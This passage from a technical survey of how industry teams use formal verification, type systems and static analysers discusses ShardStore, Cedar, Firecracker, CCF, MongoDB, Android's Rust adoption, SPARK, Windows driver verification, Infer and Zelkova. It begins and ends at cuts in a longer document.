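The checks also changed how the team worked. After the first component's model exposed several issues, ShardStore's engineers urged the experts to make the checks block releases. Code reviewers began routinely asking whether new concurrent code needed a harness, a short program that sets up a situation for the model checker and specifies what must be true. Four engineers have written harnesses, although nobody on the team had used formal methods before. The handover was far from complete, since experts were still the last to edit 82% of the lines in the checks, but the engineers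 had taken over almost all updates to the models.

The choice of language probably mattered most here. The experts first wrote models in Alloy and other modelling languages, and planned to build tools for comparing them with the Rust code. They switched to writing the models in Rust after talking to the team about long-term maintenance. Engineers could then use the models in ordinary unit tests, for example by putting the hash map in place of the real index when testing another component. The build breaks if someone changes the code without updating the model.

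The checks missed at least one bug they should have caught. An engineer had added a cache to one component, and every test made it so large that the data was nearly always in it. The code for fetching missing data therefore hardly ever ran. A later change introduced a bug in that code, and a human reviewer noticed it. When the team made the cache smaller, the checks found the bug too. Partly because of this episode, the team now measures which code the checks reach, so that it can spot new features they don't test.

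### Cedar's proved model

A reader can easily see that a hash map does what an index should do, but a model of a whole language is harder to judge by eye, so Cedar's developers proved properties of their model. Cedar is AWS's open-source language for access rules. A rule might permit people to edit any list they own, or forbid interns from creating new lists, and Cedar's engine uses the rules to allow or deny each request.

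*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. An earlier version used Dafny, a similar language. The team proved, for example, that the engine denies a request whenever a "forbid" rule applies to it. The most laborious proof was about the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. It showed that evaluating a rule the validator has accepted never causes a type error.

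These proofs cover 1,673 lines of Lean, but AWS's customers run a separate Rust version of about 15,700 lines. Every day, the team generates millions of random rules and requests and compares the two versions' answers. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean version in production, which would have removed the need for the comparison. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean and because engineers would have had to debug the C code that Lean generates. They also considered proving the Rust code correct but thought the tools were not ready, so the production code is tested against the Lean version but not proved correct.

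Trying to prove the validator correct exposed four bugs in it. One was an endless loop that the random tests had missed because the inputs that trigger it are rare. Random testing found 21 more bugs, 10 by comparing the two versions and 11 by checking properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

Some of these findings changed what the team shipped. The comparison exposed a bug in an outside package for reading internet addresses, and the team eventually replaced the package with its own code. It also showed that the two versions measured text length differently, since a single visible character can take up several bytes. The team concluded that the length feature would confuse users more than help them and dropped it before release.

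Random comparison can find only the bugs that its inputs trigger. In a typical run, over a third of the conditions in Cedar's generated rules were just "true" or "false", which tests very little, so the team wrote another generator that reduced the share to under 10%. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that testing missed, including crashes on badly formed rules, a kind of input the generators never produced.

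### Proofs about Firecracker's own code

Kani, an AWS tool that analyses Rust code directly, found another bug that Cedar's comparison had missed. A text search function could crash when the search term contained a character longer than one byte. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works. A harness looks like a unit test, except that an input can stand for every possible value of its type. Kani unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and translates the code into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input breaks a check. If a solver finds that there is no solution, the checks hold for all inputs up to that number of loop steps.

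AWS uses Kani on Firecracker, the program that runs customers' code in small virtual machines for its Lambda service. Each virtual machine, or guest, has simulated devices such as a disk, and exchanges data with them through memory shared with the host. Because a malicious guest can write anything there, the engineers let the guest's memory hold any values and checked that Firecracker still followed a part of VirtIO, the standard for such devices. Kani found that a guest could crash Firecracker at start-up by placing a data queue at an address in a reserved range.

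Firecracker also limits how much data each guest can read and write per second. Whether it enforces the limit depends on exactly when it reads the clock, which ordinary tests cannot control. The engineers replaced the clock with one that may return any time no earlier than the last. Kani then found a rounding error that let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Testing with random inputs had missed this error.

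Firecracker's 34 harnesses run on every code change and take 21 minutes. They cannot fall behind the way a separate model can, because Kani checks the production code itself. But each harness covers only a small piece of code. Kani could not show within an hour that a short function returns a common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. When Delmas and colleagues gave it an invariant for the function's loop, it finished in 0.54 seconds, but only for the weaker claim that the result is positive.

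Brooker and Desai write that Kani ensures the critical properties of the device boundary whatever the guest does, but this is true only of the properties that the harnesses state, and only if the harnesses' assumptions are right. For example, nothing checks that the replacement clock can do everything the real one can. An assumption that no input satisfies would make every check pass.

### Checking what the system did

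Protocols that run across many machines are too large for a Kani harness, but engineers can record what the machines do and check whether the specification allows it. In 2023, AWS built PObserve, which compares logs with a specification written in P. For the two-server storage service described earlier, it could detect that the primary had acknowledged a write before the backup confirmed storing it. PObserve works on logs from production as well as from tests, so it also covers situations no tester thought of, but it detects a violation only after it has happened. Brooker and Desai think PObserve makes specifications much more valuable, but they report no bug it found and no decision it changed.

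Engineers at MongoDB had already tried to check logs in this way and had given up. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that two engineers added logging to the company's database server and compared the logs with a TLA+ specification of how servers determine which writes a majority of them have stored.

Their first problem was recording the server's state. Because the server does many things at once, the logging code had to hold several locks to take a consistent snapshot, and acquiring them in the wrong order could have frozen the program. Solving this took about a month.

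The specification was also too simple. It was written to explain and check one aspect of the design, so it allowed at most one leader at a time. Real servers can briefly have two, so a log could violate the specification even though nothing was wrong. Another mismatch came from a genuine flaw that the engineers already knew about. It appeared four steps into one log and left the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. The engineers added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines, and the time needed to model check it rose from two seconds to 14 minutes. After ten weeks they had checked logs from only six tests. They stopped because they expected the next specification to take nearly as much work as the first.

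Microsoft's engineers succeeded with the same method on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for services whose users do not have to trust the operator of the machines. CCF has 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merge about 16 changes a week. Its servers use a modified version of the published Raft protocol to agree on the order of transactions. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe six serious bugs they found in the modified protocol and fixed before any customer noticed them.

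One of these bugs was found by combining log checking with model checking. CCF's leader sends new log entries to the other servers and keeps a number for each server that records how much of the log that server has. Once a majority has an entry, the leader marks it as permanent. In the logs, the leader sometimes lowered a server's number after that server rejected a message, which the specification did not allow. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code. The TLA+ model checker, simulating random runs, then found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader marked entries as permanent too early. A test based on that sequence confirmed the bug in the real code. Model checking the old specification could not have found the bug, because it did not include the faulty behaviour.

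CCF's existing tests already triggered another of the six bugs, but they passed because they did not check enough. The first fix for a third bug passed every test and went into the code. Months later, after the engineers revised the specification to match the code more closely, the model checker showed that the fix was unsafe.

Howard and colleagues think MongoDB's attempt ran into trouble because its engineers did not have the model checker infer values missing from the logs. Davis, who led the MongoDB work, recalls in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (2025) that the team knew of this option but feared it would let bugs through. The tools had also improved since 2020. Microsoft's engineers extended the model checker, and one of the new search methods cut the time to check a log from about an hour to less than a second. The engineers also tested the protocol code separately from the rest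 of CCF, with a single clock for all servers, which made consistent logs much easier to record.

The first specification took Microsoft about two months of work, not much less than MongoDB had spent. The second took only a week because it was simpler, had been written with the code in mind, and needed no new logging inside CCF. MongoDB's engineers had not expected a second specification to go so much faster. Davis now says he would make the specification and the code agree from the start and fix every mismatch immediately, which is largely what Microsoft did. The log checks now run automatically as CCF changes, and its engineers treat the specification as the authority on what the protocol should do.

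A mismatch does not always lead to a change in the code. The model checker also found that a CCF server that had just lost its leadership could answer a read with slightly old data. Howard and colleagues judged this acceptable for most applications and left it, but they hope to use the specification to explain the guarantee more clearly to developers.

### Generating tests from the specification

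MongoDB's engineers had more success in the opposite direction, using a specification to generate tests for the code. One of the company's products let mobile apps edit data offline and merge their changes later. The apps and the central server had shared C++ code for merging, but MongoDB was rewriting the server's version in Go, and the two versions had to resolve every conflict identically.

Hirschhorn translated the rules for merging changes to lists from C++ into TLA+. The model checker crashed when he ran it, and he traced the crash to a real bug that years of use and extensive random testing had not revealed. If one user swapped two items in a list while another moved an item, the merge never finished. Because of the bug, the team decided not to support the swap operation in the new server and began to phase it out of the existing code.

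Hirschhorn then used a program to turn every remaining behaviour of the specification into a test. The C++ code passed all 4,913 tests, which together exercised all 86 branches of the merging code. The existing handwritten tests exercised 18 branches, and about eight million runs of a random tester exercised 79. The whole project took one engineer four weeks.

The method worked because the merging code was only about 1,000 lines long and always gave the same result for the same input, and because Hirschhorn had copied the specification directly from it. The state space was also small, because three users each made one change to a three-item list. MongoDB has since used the method on WiredTiger, the part of its database that stores data on a single machine. According to MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026), generating and running 87,143 tests for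 a model with two keys and two transactions takes about 40 minutes.

The method is much harder to use on protocols like the one for which log checking did not work. A test can follow a specified sequence only if it controls the order of events, but in MongoDB's server an election can start at any time. The engineers could have forced the order by adding pauses to the server, but they thought this would change its behaviour so much that the results would be doubtful.

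## What changes when a programming language rules out a class of errors?

The engineers at AWS, Microsoft and MongoDB each had to write a specification for one system and then keep it consistent with the code. A type system removes both tasks for a few properties, because the specification is part of the language and the compiler checks the program against it at every build.

### A proof at every build

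A type system is a set of rules for assigning types to expressions. For example, if f takes a value of type A and returns a value of type B, and x has type A, then f(x) has type B. The compiler applies the rules to every expression in the program, starting from the smallest. If it finds a rule that applies to each one, it has in effect built a proof that every operation receives the kind of value it can handle. If an engineer passes a fine to a function that expects a borrower, no rule applies, and the build stops.

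That proof concerns the program's text. The language's designers do a second proof, once for the language, that connects the first to what the program does when it runs. They show that a program the rules accept can always take its next step without a forbidden operation, and that the rules would still accept it after the step. Being well typed is therefore an invariant, and the result is called a soundness theorem.

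The compiler checks each function against the declared types of the functions it calls, without analyzing their bodies. This keeps the check fast enough to run on millions of lines several times a day, but it also limits the properties that a type system can express.

### Ownership and borrowing

C and C++ leave the management of memory to the programmer. A program asks for a block of memory, uses it and frees it. If it later reads the block through an old pointer, it has a use-after-free error. By then the block may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker chose. Java and Kotlin prevent this with a garbage collector, which frees a block only when nothing refers to it any more, at some cost in speed and memory. Rust prevents it at compile time with these rules:

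- Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value.
- Assigning a value to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves the ownership, and the old name stops working. (Simple values such as numbers are exempt, because the program copies them.)
- A reference borrows a value without owning it. At any moment a value may have many references that only read it or a single reference that can change it, but never both.
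- No reference may outlive the value it refers to.

The following program breaks the third rule:

```
let mut loans = vec![String::from("Emma")];
let first = &loans[0];
loans.push(String::from("Ulysses"));
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list with one title, and the second borrows that title for reading. The third line adds another title. The list has room for only one, so the program has to get a larger block of memory, move the titles there and free the old block. The variable "first" would still point into the old block, so the last line would read freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program.

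Rust's compiler rejects the program without tracking blocks. The read-only reference has to last until its final use in the fourth line, but "push" needs a reference that can change the list, and Rust doesn't allow the two to overlap. The programmer can print the title before adding the new one, or copy the title first. The compiler would reject the program even if the list had enough spare room that nothing needed to move. Like a sound static analysis that raises false alarms, it rejects some safe programs because it accepts only those it can show to be safe.

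### What "unsafe" leaves to the programmer

Some code cannot follow these rules, for example because it controls hardware or calls a function written in C. Rust allows five more operations inside a block marked "unsafe". The programmer may follow a raw pointer, which the compiler does not track; call a function marked unsafe; use a global variable that can change; read a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold values of different types; and implement an unsafe trait, which means promising that a type behaves in a certain way. The compiler still applies its other checks inside the block. The programmer has to make sure that the five operations are valid and that safe code elsewhere cannot make them go wrong.

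Safe programs routinely rely on such blocks. The list in the example, for instance, is built on unsafe code in Rust's standard library. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched that library with an AI-powered scanner, and *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several errors there. Some let entirely safe code trigger undefined behaviour, which means that the language no longer defines what the program will do. In some cases the unsafe code depended on a user-supplied function being correct. A group that includes AWS researchers is trying to prove the library free of undefined behaviour, but it has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, according to Cook et al. Errors also occur at the boundary between Rust and other languages. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found them in 37 libraries.

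The compiler belongs to the trusted base too. In October 2026 somebody reported an 11-year-old flaw that made the Rust compiler accept programs written in safe Rust that read freed memory. According to Owen's *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (2026), the Rust project thinks only deliberately hostile code would exploit the flaw. Two months later Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which tested four ways to find errors with language models. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic's model was asked to prove safe Rust code type-safe and produced a five-line counterexample.

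### Android's decision to leave old code alone

Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's operating system for phones, began to move new development to the memory-safe languages Java, Kotlin and, later, Rust. Google (2024) attributes the move to the rising cost of managing memory-safety vulnerabilities. Most of the old C and C++ code stayed, and Google (2022) said that converting it was not the goal.

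The case for switching languages only for new code, even though this leaves the old unsafe code in place, is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years, the density in code of age t is proportional to e^(−t/λ). Google uses λ = 2.5 for Android and its browser project, Chromium. New code then has e² ≈ 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a survey of open-source projects, the factor is 3.4. Rewriting old code would therefore focus effort where vulnerabilities are least dense. In Google's simulation of a code base that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch languages for new code, vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

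The formula describes errors that people found with the methods of the time. Code doesn't improve with age unless someone examines it, and better search tools could uncover errors that have survived for decades. Google has also made exceptions. Chromium's engineers replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images.

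Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The newest yearly figure, which Vander Stoep reported, is below 20% for 2025. The share fell between 2019 and 2024 mainly because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell, rather than because other kinds increased. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019, which implies about 70 of other kinds. Google estimated 36 for 2024, which implies about 114 others. If the others had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would still have been only 34%.

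The 2026 share may be hard to compare with these. The November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The 2024 figures imply about 150 for all of that year, although the two counts may not cover the same components.

### Did the change of language cause the fall?

Rust cannot explain the early part of the decline. The count had already dropped to 85 by 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and that drop was about three quarters of the total decline through 2024. Yet only 21% of the new native code in Android 13, released in 2022, was in Rust, and Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust. Under Google's decay formula, if Android had stopped adding memory-safety errors altogether in 2019, the count three years later would have been about 223 × e^(−3/2.5) ≈ 67.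 The actual count was not much higher, although developers had added a good deal of new memory-unsafe code.

So something else probably helped, unless 2019 was an unusually bad year. New code in Java and Kotlin may have contributed. Google suggests that its parallel work on the safety of the old code may be why the results were better than in the simulation. Android uses a hardened memory allocator, Scudo, and the Android Open Source Project has been pressing device makers to run its compatibility tests with tools that detect memory errors.

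Such tools had not been enough elsewhere, however. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) observed that memory safety had accounted for almost the same proportion of vulnerabilities for over a decade, despite tools and guidance. In Chromium, which had barely begun to change languages, memory-safety problems still accounted for 70% of serious security bugs when Android's figure was 24%. The comparison is useful because Google develops both, but imperfect because Chromium's figure leaves out minor bugs.

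Comparing vulnerabilities per line of code gives much better evidence. By late 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One case is a tiny sample, but ordinary sampling error would only raise the Rust rate to about 1.1 per million, still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

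The Rust code is probably old enough for many of its errors to have come to light. About 1.5 million lines of it existed by the end of 2022. At the old density they would have contained 1,500 vulnerabilities, and with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about 1,000 of those should have surfaced by late 2025. Reporting habits don't seem to make Rust look safer than it is, either. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing the counts directly because the two communities treat potential vulnerabilities differently. Rust developers commonly report a library as faulty if any safe program could misuse it, whereas C developers would blame the program.

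About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they would contain about 200. Google found one, a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in a library for AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release, and Scudo, Android's memory allocator, would have made it impossible to exploit. Android's engineers have kept such defences.

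### Rollbacks and review time

Google's engineers also found that Rust made development smoother. They withdraw medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in code review.

To make the comparison fair, Vander Stoep counted only changes by Google's own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped the changes by size. He also found that Rust's advantage did not shrink from 2023 to 2025 as more developers took up the language. It should have shrunk if it had come only from enthusiasts who volunteered early.

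However, Android didn't assign changes to Rust or C++ at random. Its policy is to write new components in Rust, so a typical C++ change is more likely to touch old code that many other parts depend on, and such changes are riskier in any language. Grouping changes by size doesn't correct for this, and Google reports no comparison between new C++ components and new Rust ones. The computer scientist Laurence Tratt, who says he has a vested interest in programming languages, concedes in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (2026) that nobody has run a good experiment proving that languages affect productivity or reliability. The rollback figures probably overstate Rust's contribution, but they removed the common objection that security slows development. Google has since extended its use of Rust to the Linux kernel, firmware and, in April 2026, the Pixel phone's cellular modem software, as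 the Google security blog announced.

### SPARK and the choice of how much to prove

Rust detects many out-of-range array accesses only when the program runs, and then stops the program. This protects a phone's data, but firmware that stops may leave a device unable to start. SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada, lets engineers prove in advance that no such failure can occur. While the strength of Rust's guarantee is fixed, SPARK engineers can prove more by writing conditions that must hold before and after a function runs, which a tool tries to prove automatically.

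A guide by AdaCore, the company that maintains SPARK, and the French defence and electronics company Thales divides the possible effort into five levels. The examples here are for a program that loads new firmware:

| Level | What the tools establish | Example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK language | No hidden side effects in expressions | A first step |
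| Bronze | No reading of uninitialised data, correct data flow | The loader never uses a length it has not set | As much code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors | The firmware image never overflows its buffer | The default for critical software |
| Gold | Key integrity properties | No image runs before the loader has checked its signature | Selected parts |
| Platinum | The full functional specification | The loader does everything its requirements demand, and nothing else | A few of the most critical parts |

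Most of the work at the lower levels is making the code acceptable to the tools. From Gold upwards, engineers also have to decide and write down what the program should do. A project can hold different modules to different levels and raise a module's level later without changing language.

NVIDIA chose SPARK for some of its security-critical firmware. According to AdaCore's 2022 case study, a small NVIDIA team first tried SPARK in 2018, converting two security-sensitive programs from C in about three months. The team judged the gain in security worth the cost of training. NVIDIA's head of software security said that testing security is practically impossible because one can never tell when the testing is finished. The case study is good evidence of a changed decision, since NVIDIA's managers describe the alternative, continuing with C and more testing, and why they abandoned it. It is weaker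 evidence of the benefit, because AdaCore sells the tools and the study does not compare vulnerabilities before and after the switch.

### How many bugs would types have caught?

The Android figures concern a class of errors that accounted for most of the vulnerabilities. *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), by the computer scientists Gao, Bird and Barr, offers a more direct test for ordinary bugs in ordinary programs. JavaScript, the language of web pages, does not check types before a program runs. Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow add optional type annotations and a checker.

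The researchers took a random sample of 400 bugs that JavaScript developers had reported and fixed in public projects. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers. A bug counted as detectable if the checker reported an error that would have led the developer to it. Each checker caught about 15% of the bugs. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between roughly 11.5% and 18.5%.

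Because only the annotations changed, the design comes unusually close to showing what would have happened if the developers had used types. It could overstate the benefit, since the researchers knew where each bug was and may have written more helpful annotations than a developer would have. It could also understate the benefit, because the sample included only bugs that survived until the code was published. The original developers had already caught others in private testing, and types would have caught some of these earlier and saved time.

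An engineering manager at Microsoft told the researchers that cutting bugs by 10% overnight would be an easy choice unless it did something like double development time. The checkers would have missed 85% of the bugs, many of which came from misunderstanding what the program was supposed to do.

### Weak guarantees about all the code

If bugs were spread evenly over a program, a perfect proof about a module with 1% of the code would remove 1% of them, while a type checker that catches 15% of bugs everywhere would remove 15%. Real bugs are not spread evenly, and the proved module may be the part that guards the encryption keys. In C, however, an overflow anywhere in the program can overwrite that module's memory, so the proof holds only if the surrounding code never does this. A memory-safe language largely prevents such overwrites. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) pictures software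 as a room in which bugs live. Language guarantees shrink the room by raising the floor under every program, and verification shrinks it by pushing in a wall along particular stretches of code.

Wide coverage also lets engineers make general rules. Chromium has a "rule of 2", under which code may have at most two of three features: input from untrusted sources, an unsafe language, and high privileges. A C++ program that reads images from the web must therefore run in a sandbox, a separate process with few rights, which takes extra time and memory. An equivalent program in safe Rust may run without one. Choosing the language settles this design question for every such program, and engineers don't have to prove anything about individual programs or know that formal methods exist. The compiler's checks block release from the first day, because code that fails them does not compile.

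When a language rules out a class of errors, engineers can use stronger methods on the errors that remain. ShardStore is written in Rust, so its team could use its reference models to check for lost data instead of stray pointers. Cedar's production engine is also written in Rust, but its developers still needed proofs and random testing because a memory-safe program can give the wrong person access.

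## When do engineers act on what an automatic analyser tells them?

Engineers cannot ignore a type error that the compiler reports, because the program does not build until someone fixes it. A separate static analyser can check properties that a type system does not cover, but engineers can ignore its reports, and often do. Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon have run such analysers on a very large scale, at different points in their engineers' work.

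### Rules for Windows drivers

A device driver is the program through which an operating system controls a disk, a printer or a network card. Hardware makers write many of the drivers for Windows, but the drivers run inside the core of the system, where one error can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of Windows XP's crashes to driver bugs. Some of these bugs came from the complicated rules about which Windows functions a driver may call, and in what order. A compiler can check the number and types of the values in a call, but not whether an earlier call has made this one illegal.

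Microsoft's researchers started work on a tool to check such rules, SLAM, in early 2000, as Ball, Cook and colleagues recount in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004). *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains how it works. An engineer writes each rule as a small state machine. For example, a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation:

| Current state | After "acquire" | After "release" |
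|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Locked | Error |
| Locked | Error | Unlocked |

SLAM adds this state machine to the driver's code, so every call to "acquire" or "release" also updates the state. The driver breaks the rule if some run reaches the Error state.

A driver's variables can take too many values for a tool to try them all. SLAM therefore builds a simplified program that has the same branches, loops and calls but stores only a few true-or-false facts. If a branch depends on anything else, the simplified program can take either path. Every run of the driver corresponds to a run of the simplified program, so if the simplified program cannot reach Error, neither can the driver.

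Suppose a driver contains these lines:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

The code is correct, because it either acquires and releases the lock or does neither. SLAM starts with a single fact, "the lock is held", which it takes from the rule. The simplified program doesn't track x, so each condition can be true or false. A model checker finds a path that skips "acquire" and then performs "release", which leads to Error.

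SLAM next tests whether the real driver can follow that path. This would require x > 0 to be false in the first line and true in the third, although nothing in between changes x. A theorem prover shows that no value of x satisfies both conditions, so the alarm is false. The proof also identifies "x > 0" as the missing fact, so SLAM adds it to the simplified program and searches again. The two conditions now always agree, so no path reaches Error, and SLAM has proved that the code obeys the rule.

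If the second line were x = x + 1, the same path would require both x ≤ 0 and x + 1 > 0, where x is the value before the addition. x = 0 satisfies both, so SLAM would report a real bug and the path that leads to it.

The loop may never end, because SLAM may keep needing new facts. In practice, SLAM reached a definite answer over 96% of the time on large classes of drivers.

### How SLAM became a release gate

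Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) packaged SLAM with a set of rules and a simplified model of Windows. Driver developers had to supply only their driver's build script. Writing the rules was harder, and one senior manager said early on that it took a PhD. By 2009 SDV came with more than 210 rules. Formal-methods experts had written only 60 of them, and software engineers and interns had written or revised the rest.

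The first version found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft supplied to hardware makers. Microsoft had already tested these drivers well, and the bugs mattered because other developers often copy code from the samples.

SDV became a release gate only after its false alarms had become rare. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) report in *SLAM2* that a new version cut false alarms for an older type of driver from 25.7% to under 4%, counting checks that ended without a useful answer. They say this improvement made it possible to require SDV for Microsoft's own Windows 7 drivers. The engineers ran SDV after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed every bug that SDV found in its own drivers, but has no reliable figures for other companies' drivers.

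The rules also influenced the design of the Windows Driver Framework, Microsoft's new driver interface. Engineers wrote the interface's rules during the design phase, and if they could not express a rule naturally, the designers tried to change the interface to make it easier to verify. This is better evidence of a changed decision than the number of bugs.

Microsoft later accepted SDV's logs as evidence when it certified other companies' drivers for Windows Server. It has since retired the tool in favour of CodeQL, which stores a program as a database that engineers can query. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft says that CodeQL makes new queries simple to write and works on a broader set of driver projects. Few of the developers who replied regretted losing SDV. They complained that it had become hard to run, and one wrote that it missed serious errors it had once caught.

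The certification requirement lasted longer than the tool. *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification* (Eze, 2025) extends it to software such as antivirus and anti-cheat drivers. Developers must fix the problems that one set of CodeQL queries finds, and must now also run a second set. In 2026 Microsoft's certification software wrongly rejected analysis logs because of their version number, so Microsoft gave developers a waiver to let them submit their drivers.

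### The same analysis at two different times

Facebook's analyser, Infer, checks the company's mobile apps and servers for crashes, memory errors and other faults. Developers make thousands of changes a day to tens of millions of lines of code, so Infer cannot start from scratch each time. Instead, it analyses each procedure separately and summarises what the procedure requires from its callers and what it may return.

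Suppose the summary of a procedure that looks up a borrower includes "may return nothing". When Infer analyses a caller of that procedure, it uses the summary instead of the procedure's code. If the caller reads a phone number from the result without checking the result first, Infer reports an error. After a change, Infer does not need to analyse every procedure again. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer used summaries to find an error with a 61-step trace that ran through several levels of calls.

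Facebook's developers fixed over 70% of the findings that the Infer analyser reported in code review. They ignored its findings in nightly lists even though, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the analysts had reviewed the results by hand, assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, and thought that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

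The developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report about unrelated code makes them put aside their current problem and recall another, whereas in code review they already have the relevant code in mind. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, who may have left the company, while the right person for a new bug is probably the author of the change. Early fixes are also faster. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) puts the time to fix a defect at minutes while the engineer is writing the code, hours during review and possibly days after release.

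A third possible reason is that the nightly lists covered all the existing Android code, while the comments normally covered only bugs introduced by the change. Some of the old bugs had probably been in the apps for a long time without causing trouble, like many of those that Google's engineers reviewed in 2009. The contrast therefore shows the combined effect of better timing, a clearer owner and newer bugs.

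Infer also affected a larger decision by Facebook's Android engineers, to make the News Feed do several things at once. This can cause data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. The engineers asked for help when the analysts were still a year from launching a tool to prove that code has no races. The analysts gave up on full proof and built a simpler tool, RacerD, as part of Infer. Developers fixed about half of the problems it reported, which came to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. Benjamin Jaeger, one of the Android engineers, said the change to the News Feed "would not have been tenable" without Infer.

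Facebook built another analyser, Zoncolan, to find security bugs, and handled its findings according to how reliable they were. It posted the most reliable kinds directly on the code change, sent others to an on-call security engineer who could block the change, and put the rest on a list for security reviews. In six months Zoncolan caught 211 severe issues during code review and 122 in code already merged.

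### Could anyone on the internet read this file?

S3 stores customers' files in containers called buckets. A bucket's owner can attach a policy, which is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain requests. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. A mistake in a policy can expose private files to anyone on the internet.

Amazon's analyser, Zelkova, translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the example of a university course called CS240. Its policy lets anyone read the course files, except that students may not read the exam answers. If p is the person, a the action and r the file, the formula is

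a = read ∧ r is in cs240/ ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf).

The university wants students to see only the exam, and teaching assistants to see only the exam and the answers. A second policy describes exactly these permissions. Zelkova uses a solver to check whether any request satisfies the first policy's formula but not the second's. Such requests exist, because a stranger is not a student and can therefore read the answers. If the solver had found that none exist, that would have been a proof covering every possible request.

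Some customers had written their own checks that searched policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard meaning "everyone". AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* shows with two examples why such checks are unreliable. One policy allows everyone but denies anyone outside a named organisation, so it is not public. Another requires, among other things, that the user is called Alice, belongs to the finance department and uses two-factor authentication. This policy is still public, because anyone can open an Amazon account, create a user called Alice and meet the other conditions.

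"Public" also needs an exact definition. Amazon infers from the policy whom the owner trusts, such as a particular account, and counts the policy as public if anyone else gets access. Internet addresses are harder to judge. A company may own millions of them, but a long enough list of address ranges covers the whole internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues report in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) that Amazon consulted customers and drew the line at 2²⁴ addresses (about 16.8 million). Zelkova counts the allowed addresses quickly by grouping those that a policy treats alike, testing one from each group and adding up the sizes of the groups that get access. It finished within its three-second limit on all but about seven of 700,000 real policies.

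At first, S3 used Zelkova's answers only to label buckets as public or not public on the customer's screen. In 2018 it added a setting that refuses any new policy that Zelkova classifies as public, as AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* explains. Since April 2023 the setting has been on by default for all new buckets, so a customer who wants a public bucket must turn it off first. Amazon has since added organisation-wide controls, which AWS says override the settings of individual accounts.

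Amazon also scans its own teams' accounts. When Zelkova finds a violation, the scanner opens a ticket for the owner and closes it once the owner fixes the policy.

Checking one policy at a time can give the wrong answer when several policies interact. For example, a bucket's policy may grant access to an account whose administrator then gives a user that access. Zelkova's analysis of the bucket's policy alone would not show that this user has access. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues therefore modelled the whole system that decides on requests, using Zelkova for the individual policies (*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, 2025). They tested the model against the code and the official documentation, and the unusual cases they found led Amazon to improve the documentation.

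### Timing, owners and gates

| Check | When the result arrives | Who receives it | Can it block? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, nightly | After the code is merged | A developer whom the analysts chose | No | Almost nothing fixed |
| Infer, code review | About 15 minutes after a change | The author | No | Over 70% fixed |
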